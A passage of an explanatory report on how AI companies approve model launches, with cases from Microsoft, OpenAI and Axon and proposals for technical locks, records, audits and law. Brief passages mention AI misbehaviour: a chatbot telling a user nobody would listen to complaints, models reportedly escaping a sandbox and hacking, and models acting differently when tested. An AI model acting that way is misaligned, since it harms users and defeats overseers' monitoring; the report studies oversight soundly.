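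But an independent approver can be an insider with a different job. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied one credit rating agency, a firm that judges how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Its internal surveillance team rated complex investments more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap in accuracy between the two teams predicted later downgrades. At Thiokol, too, the people who knew most about the seals were insiders. They opposed the launch, and independence would have protected their judgment from the managers who knew less and overruled them.

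Another worry is that two approvers each leave the work to the other. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists diffused responsibility among the objections to double-checking in hospitals. It also cites a comparison in which a second check reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, a change so small that the researchers doubted its clinical relevance. In the invented example, if both approvers became less careful and each passed 55% of unsafe models, together they would pass about 30%, the same as one careful approver. Something similar happened before the Challenger launch. The director of the Marshall center heard on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had objected, but he also saw a signed document from Thiokol recommending the launch, and he did not pursue the matter.

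The hospital evidence counts less against independent approvers than it seems to. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Most of the comparisons in the review had not established whether the second check was independent, so their results may reflect copying more than real second opinions. A company can also make it harder for approvers to shift responsibility to each other by giving them different questions. One could answer for whether the model has a dangerous ability, and the other for whether the safeguards withstand attack. Each may still assume that the other's half is sound, but investigators would later know who was responsible for each judgment.

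An independent approver may also refuse too often, because refusal is safer for her than approval. She will be publicly blamed if she approves a model that causes a disaster, but if she stops one that would have helped doctors find a treatment, the patients who might have benefited will never know. Independence makes this worse, since the people who lose from an unnecessary refusal can't punish her for it. Requiring written reasons, allowing appeals to the board, and judging her on the quality of her reasoning rather than on whether anything went wrong all help a little.

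Even an approver outside the company can face pressure to approve as well as to refuse. The US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a new medicine off the market, works to deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that its approvals pile up just before those deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Other differences between the drugs may explain part of this correlation, but it suggests that deadlines influence even a regulator that drug companies cannot dismiss. This is another reason for a company to send a launch still undecided at its deadline to a higher body instead of pressing the approver to say yes.

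A more serious objection is that if a careful developer waits, careless competitors set the pace. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. Wrongly refusing a launch then means harm to the public as well as lost sales. If that doubles the total loss, a bad launch must do twice as much damage before the second approver is worth having. This reasoning will sometimes be correct, and considering it is part of an approver's job.

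The risk of losing ground to competitors may be a reason to launch, but it gives no reason to let the sponsors decide. An independent approver can hear the same argument and accept it when the evidence is good. Anthropic's policy gives roughly this role to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The delay is also usually short. A three-week review will rarely determine which company leads the industry, and when it might, the directors should want to know before the launch.

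Giving the decision to one accountable chief executive may be clearer than giving several people vetoes. She can weigh the benefits and dangers together, decide quickly, and take the blame. Veto holders each tend to see only one part of the problem, and may trade favours or wait for someone else to object. The Challenger disaster gives this argument some support, because the officials with the highest authority over the launch could all truthfully testify that nobody had told them about Thiokol's objections. If one of them had been personally responsible for finding out, the seven astronauts might have lived.

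Blame after a disaster does little for the people harmed, however, and a chief executive who decides alone is also the launch's most powerful sponsor. The results also depend heavily on who that person is. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised. Their model concerns whole economies, but the reasoning carries over to a company where the chief executive chooses every approver, because a good chief executive may choose excellent people and a successor may replace them all.

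A company can keep much of the clarity about who is responsible by letting only the chief executive order a launch and giving one independent approver the power to stop it. The chief executive is then accountable for every model launched, and the approver has to justify each refusal in writing. Adding more vetoes soon becomes hard to justify, because each approver will block some safe models. If five approvers each passed 90% of safe models, and their decisions were independent of one another, only 59% of safe models would pass all five.

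## Launching before the required body has decided

Even an independent, well-informed approver has no effect on a launch that goes ahead before she decides. The best-documented examples come from Microsoft and OpenAI, which set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review their most advanced models before release. Press accounts tend to conflate three events. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the DSB's clearance. OpenAI's directors heard that the DSB had approved features that it had not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly claimed that a later model did not need the DSB's review. Different people were responsible for each event, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

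### The Deployment Safety Board

Either company could release a model to the public. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built them into products such as the Bing search engine. In a statement for the 2023 AI safety summit in the United Kingdom, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) before a model's first release or its use in a product. They set up this process in 2021, two years before METR published its proposal for company safety policies.

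For each review, staff at both companies prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. It included the results of deliberate attacks on the model and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. Microsoft then did a second review alone, once the model was in a product and the company could test filters and other protections there. Microsoft said GPT-4 was one of the models that had gone through the joint process.

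This was a sensible design, especially for 2021, because the companies set the trigger in advance and the review was supposed to come before the release. But Microsoft's description doesn't give the thresholds, the DSB's members or the number of votes needed for approval. It also leaves open what happened if the two companies' representatives disagreed, and whether a trial with a limited group of users counted as a release, which had already come up in practice by the time Microsoft published the description.

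### The test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until the following March. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft began the test without the DSB's approval. The DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users and, by his account, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

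Kokotajlo's knowledge was second-hand. He was prepared to give up about $1.7 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. This is good evidence that he believed what he said, but his informants could still have been wrong.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied the claims in the same story, which The Japan Times (2024) carried on 5 June. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the DSB had reviewed and approved it.

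Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the confirmation followed a New Yorker investigation published on 7 April 2026, 22 months after the denial. That date comes from one outlet's summary, and Microsoft may have corrected itself sooner, but the test itself no longer seems to be in dispute. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey had also described the test and the missing approval in a book excerpt summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

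Shaw may have made an honest mistake. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020, at first with older models, so he could have confused one test with another. But that would mean Microsoft could not reliably establish which model it had given to the public about 18 months earlier.

The wider launch of the new Bing in February 2023 was a separate decision. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building an unreleased version of GPT-4 into the search engine. If Shaw was right about the approval, Microsoft rejected its partner's advice on that occasion but had the clearance it needed. In India it had no clearance. (The New Yorker, in Madhyamam's summary, reports that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test as well, so Microsoft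 may have ignored a warning both times.)

Microsoft's test had some merit, because a small trial can reveal faults before a product reaches everyone. Microsoft's 2023 statement lists gradual release among the safeguards for its chatbot. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, thought that the model in the Indian test posed little risk and that the precedent mattered more. She seems right. If the risk was low, the DSB could have approved the test quickly, perhaps with a limit on the number of users. Instead, Microsoft decided alone to test the model on people who did not know it was unreleased.

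Once the test had started, the DSB could object only by confronting one of its two parent companies about a product that was already running, just before a major launch. It may have had good reasons for letting the wider release continue. But if Kokotajlo's account is accurate, Microsoft faced no consequences for starting without approval, and other product teams could easily have noticed.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

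In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The New Yorker also reported that directors were assured the DSB had approved GPT-4 features, and that Toner found it had not approved some of them. The magazine drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, so its account does not just repeat Hagey's, though Toner may well have been a source for both.

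In this case the DSB had done its job. The alleged failure was in what Altman told the directors about its decisions, and that doesn't mean OpenAI later released the other two enhancements without approval. Altman could also have misunderstood the outcome of a complicated review.

Even an honest error of this kind is harmful. Directors who believe that a specialist body has approved three features have little reason to investigate them. If the report is false, they lose the benefit of the specialists' refusal and are less likely to use their own power to stop the launch. Toner made a wider complaint on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024).

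The directors do not seem to have received a proper report about India either. According to Madhyamam's summary of The New Yorker's reporting, Tasha McCauley, another director, heard of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". But the same summary also reports that Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leadership. If so, Altman may not have known about it when he met the directors.

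Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that the directors learned from Twitter about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. None of the accounts identifies a rule that required the directors' approval for that launch. Because they had no notice, they could have used their power to reverse the launch only after the public had the product.

### The exemption that Murati questioned

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had improperly become a for-profit business and abandoned its charitable goals. In that case, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard recorded testimony on 6 May 2026 from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the DSB's review. She said this was wrong and that she sent the model to the DSB anyway. Earlier press accounts of what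 appears to be the same episode identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

Unlike Microsoft's test in India, this was at most an attempted bypass, because the model did go to the DSB. It went there because Murati did not take Altman's word for what the lawyers had decided. A less senior employee, or one with a launch to deliver that week, might well have gladly accepted that the review was unnecessary.

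There was some case for exempting GPT-4 Turbo, because the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 and somebody could sincerely have regarded the new model as an update to it. But a company's lawyers can at most say whether an agreement with Microsoft requires a review, and they are not well placed to judge whether a model has become more dangerous since the last one. Legal advice is also usually confidential, so an employee who hears that "legal" has exempted a launch may hesitate to ask why, and outsiders will probably never see the reasoning.

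Murati is not a neutral witness, since she now runs her own AI company. She also had broader grievances. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But when the directors dismissed him in 2023, she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed them to justify their decision more fully. It therefore seems unlikely that she had long been looking for a reason to get rid of him.

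Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to them, which supports Toner's account. But she is more closely connected to one side of the case, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children.

Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with the testimony of Murati, Toner and others. He replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Two years earlier, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held had responded to Kokotajlo and other critics by saying that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In these replies, neither Altman nor Held explained where the supposed exemption came from or which GPT-4 features the DSB had approved.

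The jury's verdict doesn't establish whether Altman had misled Murati, whether he had misreported the DSB's decisions to the directors, or whether Microsoft had needed clearance in India. It settled whether Musk could succeed on claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose and its change into a profit-making company, and jurors could decide those claims for either side without answering the other questions. The trial's main evidence on those questions is Murati's sworn account, which carries more weight than an anonymous newspaper quotation, but no court has made a finding on it.

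### A launch party before the tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began. The testers then had about a week. One person told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

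In this case, the people responsible for testing did their tests before the launch, but the timetable may have made approval the only practical answer.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on a Monday and its reviewers start testing it the Monday before. Fixing a serious fault and repeating the relevant tests takes three working days. If the reviewers find a fault on Monday or Tuesday, the engineers can fix and retest it by Friday. If they find it after Tuesday, the company has to postpone the launch or go ahead with the fault. If faults are equally likely to turn up on each of the five days, 60% of them will be found too late to fix before the planned launch. The reviewers know this before they start, and it very likely sometimes affects how hard they look for faults late in the week.

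A large launch needs a date, and a week of review may be enough for a model that closely resembles the previous one. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated the model medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other categories, and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release such a model. It is still useful to check whether the reviewers could have moved the date and whether they knew they could. In May 2024, a reviewer who wanted more time would have had to ask for it after the invitations to the launch party had gone out. OpenAI did shelve a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026.

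### Axon and the Taser drone

In 2022, Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts who advised it on new products. That spring, the board voted eight to four against a limited trial in which police would use a drone armed with a Taser. The members were beginning work on a public report when a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May.

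On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The plan went well beyond the trial the members had voted on and involved surveillance they had not had a chance to study. Several members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned within days. By then, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had paused the project.

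Axon broke no approval rule, since the ethics board could only advise. It had also announced the product rather than sold it, which made the decision easier to reverse. But an announcement changes what reviewers have to decide. Before 2 June, the board could have advised against the wider plan in private, with little harm to the company. Afterwards, the same advice meant asking Smith to publicly retreat from a promise he had made to frightened parents. A company that announces a launch "subject to review" puts its reviewers in much the same position, even though the wording sounds more respectful.

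The resignations may have helped keep the project on hold, and the public criticism probably did too. But board members can object by resigning only once. Axon lost the nine people who had shown they would oppose it, and they would not be on an ethics board to review its next drone proposal.

### Five ways of going ahead

In the accounts from Microsoft, OpenAI and Axon, the required or expected decision went missing in five different ways.

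| What happened to the decision | Example | What the reviewers know | Why others may not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody submitted the launch | GPT-4 on Bing in India, 2022 | Nothing, until the product is in use | No file exists, so nobody is waiting for an answer |
| Somebody claimed an exemption | GPT-4 Turbo, by Murati's account | Nothing, if staff accept the claim | The launch appears to comply with the rules |
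| Somebody falsely reported approval | GPT-4 features, 2022 | Their own decision, but not what others have heard | People who believe the report stop asking |
| The decision was still pending | Axon's drone, 2022 | An earlier or narrower version of the proposal | The sponsor can treat an unfinished review as a lack of objections |
| The deadline left no room to refuse | GPT-4o, 2024 | Whatever the tests had time to reveal | The records show a completed review |

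These failures call for different evidence. An investigator can prove that nobody submitted a launch by comparing the date users first had the model with the date the reviewers received the file. To expose a false report of approval, she needs both the reviewers' own record of their decision and the minutes of the meeting where someone reported it. If someone claims an exemption, she has to find out who had the power to grant it and whether that person did. If the deadline was impossible, all the documents may be in order, and she has to ask the testers what they would have done with two more weeks.

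A false report may be a lie or a misunderstanding, but a tight deadline usually involves neither. Everyone involved in the GPT-4o launch could have acted in good faith. The product team wanted a date, the testers did what they could in the time they had, and the executives saw a completed review. Because GPT-4o had a completed review, a technical lock that prevents any launch without a recorded approval would have made no difference to it, though it would have stopped the Indian test.

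One launch can go wrong in several of these ways. Suppose the sponsor of a model at Calder, the invented developer, decides that the model is only a minor update and does not submit it for a full review. When a director asks about it, he says the safety people are happy, because one of them raised no objection over lunch. He has claimed an exemption, failed to submit the launch and reported an approval that nobody gave, perhaps without saying anything he would consider a lie.

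All of this assumes that a rule requires the launch to wait. OpenAI could launch a model without the Safety Advisory Group's advice and not break any rule in its Preparedness Framework, so an outsider who checked only for broken rules would find nothing wrong.

At OpenAI, individuals discovered the problems, and no procedure was designed to catch them. Toner found out what the DSB had actually approved, Murati doubted the exemption, and somebody told McCauley about India after a meeting. These cases became public, but if exposure depended on such people, there may have been others that nobody happened to ask about.

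### What a harmless outcome proves

The absence of a disaster after a launch does not show that the missing or hurried review would only have wasted time. People who launch without approval can usually point out afterwards that nothing terrible happened. Nobody has linked a catastrophe to the Indian test, and GPT-4o did not turn out to be dangerous in the ways that the testers were checking for.

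A single harmless launch is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose Calder's staff think a certain kind of unreviewed launch is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 10% chance of serious harm. They launch one model without review, and nothing goes wrong. That outcome had a 99% chance if the risk is 1% and a 90% chance if it is 10%, so the probability that the lower figure is right rises only from 50% to 52%, since 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90) = 0.52.

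After ten harmless launches, the probability that the pessimists are wrong reaches 72%. The company has gained some evidence, but gathering it was dangerous. If the pessimists were right, the chance of at least one serious accident in those ten launches was 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but each new model tends to be more capable than the last. NASA's managers made a similar mistake about foam strikes on the space shuttle.

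Whether skipping a review was a good decision depends on what people could have known at the time. Suppose that a review would cost Calder $3 million in delayed sales, that an unreviewed launch has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of harm, and that the review would prevent half of that harm. On average, the review would prevent $5 million of harm and cost $3 million, so Calder should carry it out. If Calder skips it, there is still a 95% chance that nothing will go wrong, in which case the manager who skipped the review will look decisive and may be promoted.

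Whether a trial seems harmless can also depend on where one looks for harm. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Users in India seem to have had disturbing exchanges with the chatbot months earlier, Fortune (2023) reported. One of them posted an exchange on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen. GPT-4 may not have produced those replies, because Microsoft had also used older models in India. Either way, Microsoft had a warning about its product well before the wider launch. Reviewers could have made access to such complaints a condition of approving the trial. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned there.

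Launching before the decision can also weaken the next review. A reviewer who learns that a product team went ahead without her, and that nobody minded, has less reason to review the next file carefully, and the team has less reason to send it. Campbell's concern about precedent applies even if Microsoft's test in India was completely safe, because the same companies were going to need the same process for much more powerful models.

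A company may still learn from a bypass that its rule is too strict. If a review body has delayed 40 minor updates and found nothing wrong with any of them, the company should probably exempt that kind of update when it next revises the rules. It can use an unauthorised launch as part of the evidence if somebody records it as unauthorised. In some emergencies, such as when criminals are already exploiting a security hole that the launch would fix, waiting may also do more harm than going ahead. None of the accounts of the Indian test, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o describes such an emergency.

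The same caution applies when an unreviewed launch turns out badly, because the reviewers might have approved it too. Shaw said that the responsible body had reviewed and approved Microsoft's release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, and the chatbot still declared its love to a journalist. Clearance from the DSB might not have made the Indian test safer, but it would have meant that people other than the product's sponsors had looked at the risk before users encountered it, and that whoever approved the test could later be asked why.

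## Making the rule hold: technical gates, records, audits and law

A company can make an approval rule hard to skip by building it into the software that gives people access to a model. If the software blocks access until an approval is recorded, a manager who wants to launch early has to bypass the block, which takes more effort and leaves more traces than not sending a file to the reviewers.

### A lock on the release system

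Calder, the invented developer, could base such a lock on a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that is computed from the weights and changes if the weights do. The approver signs an electronic record containing the fingerprint, the users she has approved, the safeguards that must be running and the date her approval expires. Calder's servers check for a valid record before answering any request from outside the company. If the engineers retrain the model after she signs, its fingerprint no longer matches the record and the approval stops working. If the sales team signs up a reseller whose customers the approver never considered, those customers' requests fail too.

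The product team must not be able to sign the record or switch off the check. Engineers can usually get round software they maintain, so Calder should require two people from different departments to change the check, and alert the board's safety committee whenever they do. Calder also needs an emergency route, for instance to release a fix for a security hole that criminals are already using. The chief executive could open access for 48 hours, with an automatic message to every director. Without an official route, engineers will probably build an unofficial one, and people will start using it when there is no emergency.

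OpenAI already has some of the tools needed to enforce a launch approval rule. It lists approval by several people and detailed logs among its protections for the weights of unreleased models, and its Control Room system blocks research jobs that lack an approved safety case. If OpenAI can require several people to approve an employee's access to the weights, it can require the same for a public launch.

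A technical gate can block unapproved launches only on the release routes it covers. It can't stop a partner that holds its own copy of the model from launching that copy, and it lets an approved launch through even if the approval was careless.

### Written reasons, and who keeps them

The approval record should include the approver's reasons, and someone other than the launch's sponsor should keep it. If a review body approves only one of three features, its secretary can send the decision straight to the directors, naming the two it did not approve. A chief executive's mistaken summary can then do little harm. With such a document, Helen Toner would not have had to find out for herself which GPT-4 features the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved.

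Exemptions need a record too, and it should not exist only in the legal department's confidential files.

Good records also make an investigation easier. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. An investigator who knows that a company must keep a dated record of every launch can ask for that record by name, but she may not know what to ask for if the company's reasons for a launch are scattered across thousands of chat messages.

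### Partners and directors

If a partner has its own copy of a model, the developer needs a contract that requires the partner to wait for launch approval. The contract should count any use by people outside the two companies, even a small trial, as a release, and should let the developer inspect the partner's access logs. It should also set a penalty large enough to make waiting more profitable than releasing early. If releasing early is worth $5 million to the partner and the developer has a 50% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $10 million. In general, it must exceed *G*/*p*, where *G* is the gain from releasing early and *p* is the chance of detection.

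A developer that depends on its partner may not enforce even a well-drafted penalty. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, so it seems very unlikely that it would have demanded millions of dollars from Microsoft over a test in India. Microsoft would have needed a lock on its release system that people outside the Bing team controlled.

Directors should get advance notice of a launch without relying on the sponsor to send it. Calder's release system could notify them automatically when someone books a launch date, and include the assigned risk level and the required approver's name. It should also send them a monthly list of exemptions with the manager's name beside each one. Directors will probably ask questions if the same name appears repeatedly.

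### Staff as a check, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Some problems will get past any technical gate, such as a major change labelled as a minor update. An employee may notice, as Mira Murati did when she doubted that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt from review. Companies should give staff a way to ask whether the required body has made a decision and where it is recorded. An engineer can ask this without claiming the model is dangerous or disclosing anything outside the company. Someone outside the product team should have to produce the record within, say, two working days, or hold the launch.

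Employees will use the channel only if they think it is safe, and many at OpenAI may now have doubts. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by the Financial Express, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

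The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only reason the company gave was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the researchers' open letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

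Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she had then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

These accounts do not show why OpenAI dismissed the three. A company can have a good reason that it cannot publish, and people who have lost their jobs may prefer the explanation that reflects best on them. But OpenAI accused them of something worse than they had described without saying what it was, so nobody outside the company can check the accusation. Balesni, quoted in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), thinks the company put its near-term corporate interests first, but he and Korbak are both inferring its motive.

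The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before, and unsure what they could discuss with outside experts. Staff may also remember earlier cases. In 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that two researchers from the company's Superalignment team had lost their jobs for allegedly leaking information. Employees who can't tell what they are allowed to discuss will tend to say much less than the rules permit, even if every one of these dismissals was justified.

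So far as the public accounts show, none of the three had reported a missing approval, so the episode doesn't directly test the kind of channel Calder needs. But it suggests that before a company dismisses someone whose job is to challenge its safety decisions, a committee of outside directors should see the reasons in writing and hear from the employee. The company could suspend the person's access to secrets in the meantime. The three researchers' letter to the board and its Safety and Security Committee came after they had lost their jobs.

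Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists whistleblower protections among the main parts of the state's frontier AI law. They cover employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it is unclear whether it would protect a researcher in Korbak's position who talked to one.

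### Auditing whether the company followed its rules

An auditor of compliance with the approval rule checks whether the right person approved each launch, with the right evidence and before users had access. The auditor doesn't need to decide whether the model was safe.

How many unapproved launches she finds depends on her method. Suppose Calder makes 200 launches in a year and four of them lacked the required approval. If she picks 30 at random, she has only a 48% chance of including at least one of the four. If she compares the full list of signed approvals with the server logs, which record when outsiders first used each model, she will find all four, as long as the logs are complete and unaltered. Somebody has to read the files to catch launches with a valid signature but the wrong risk level, so she still needs a sample for those.

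OpenAI partly checks its own adherence to its Frontier Governance Framework. It assesses the framework at least once every 12 months, and if it finds a departure that matters under the EU code, it promises to write and carry out a plan to correct it. The legal department decides which factors the assessment considers. A company can discover honest mistakes this way, but a legal department that has approved a doubtful exemption is unlikely to be the best reviewer of that exemption.

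### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company's own staff use a model. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo does this kind of work, so it stands to gain from the argument. But it is plainly right about the Hugging Face attack, which no check on a finished model could have prevented.

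Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes six people with company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to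 publish.

Anthropic requires an evaluator, among other conditions, to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's position is weaker because it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict the bank's business and that the bank can't swap for another.

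OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring systems, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

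In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators don't get an employee's general access. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. It can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is useful, but if an employee remarked that "we never had time to finish the tests", the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

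Neither company has announced that these evaluators can stop a launch. They can influence one only through what they tell the company or publish, and a report published two months after a release comes too late to affect it. METR may at least examine Anthropic's practices, so it could report that a model was released without the Responsible Scaling Officer's signature. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none seems designed to check who approved what.

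A company could give evaluators more influence without giving them a veto. Its release system could require the evaluator to sign a statement that it had received the evidence it asked for. The evaluator could sign even if it disagreed with the decision. A sponsor would then gain nothing by withholding evidence, and the directors would know that somebody outside the company had seen it before the launch.

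### What the laws require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the American laws on how a company should reach its decision. A developer that signs the code may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must also assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring those risks, and for checking that the whole system works. The code describes one way to do this, which is to give a monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This would keep the role separate from the people most obviously backing a launch.

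A company that signs the EU's code of practice must explain in its report to the EU's AI Office how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders' views informed the decision. This comes close to a compulsory decision record. But the code lets each company choose who decides, and it doesn't require companies to give their directors the power to refuse. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

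California's *SB 53* requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. A company could satisfy both requirements with a rule that its chief executive makes that decision alone. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

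SB 53 requires more than disclosure of approval rules, because a large developer that publishes one must follow it. The first public test of this duty came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the watchdog Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and that this one could not, a conclusion its Safety Advisory Group supported. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". If a company may settle an ambiguity in its own favour at launch, a duty to follow the text does little to constrain it. An approval rule should therefore identify the approver by job title and specify what happens if that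 person has not decided.

Which document contains the approval rule also matters. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one SB 53 requires, but that document refers readers to Appendix B of the older Preparedness Framework for "additional detail" on who decides. A court might treat Appendix B as part of the legal framework or as background. SB 53 also gives a company up to 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, so management could perhaps change an inconvenient approval rule on the day of a launch and not explain the change until a month later.

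The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. By the *G*/*p* rule, the fine would not deter a company that expected to lose $10 million by waiting, even if detection were certain. A public finding that the company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53's incident reports would seldom reveal a missing approval. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack did not qualify. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED he still considers it strong but unfinished. California sued OpenAI over the attack under much older kinds of law, alleging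 public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

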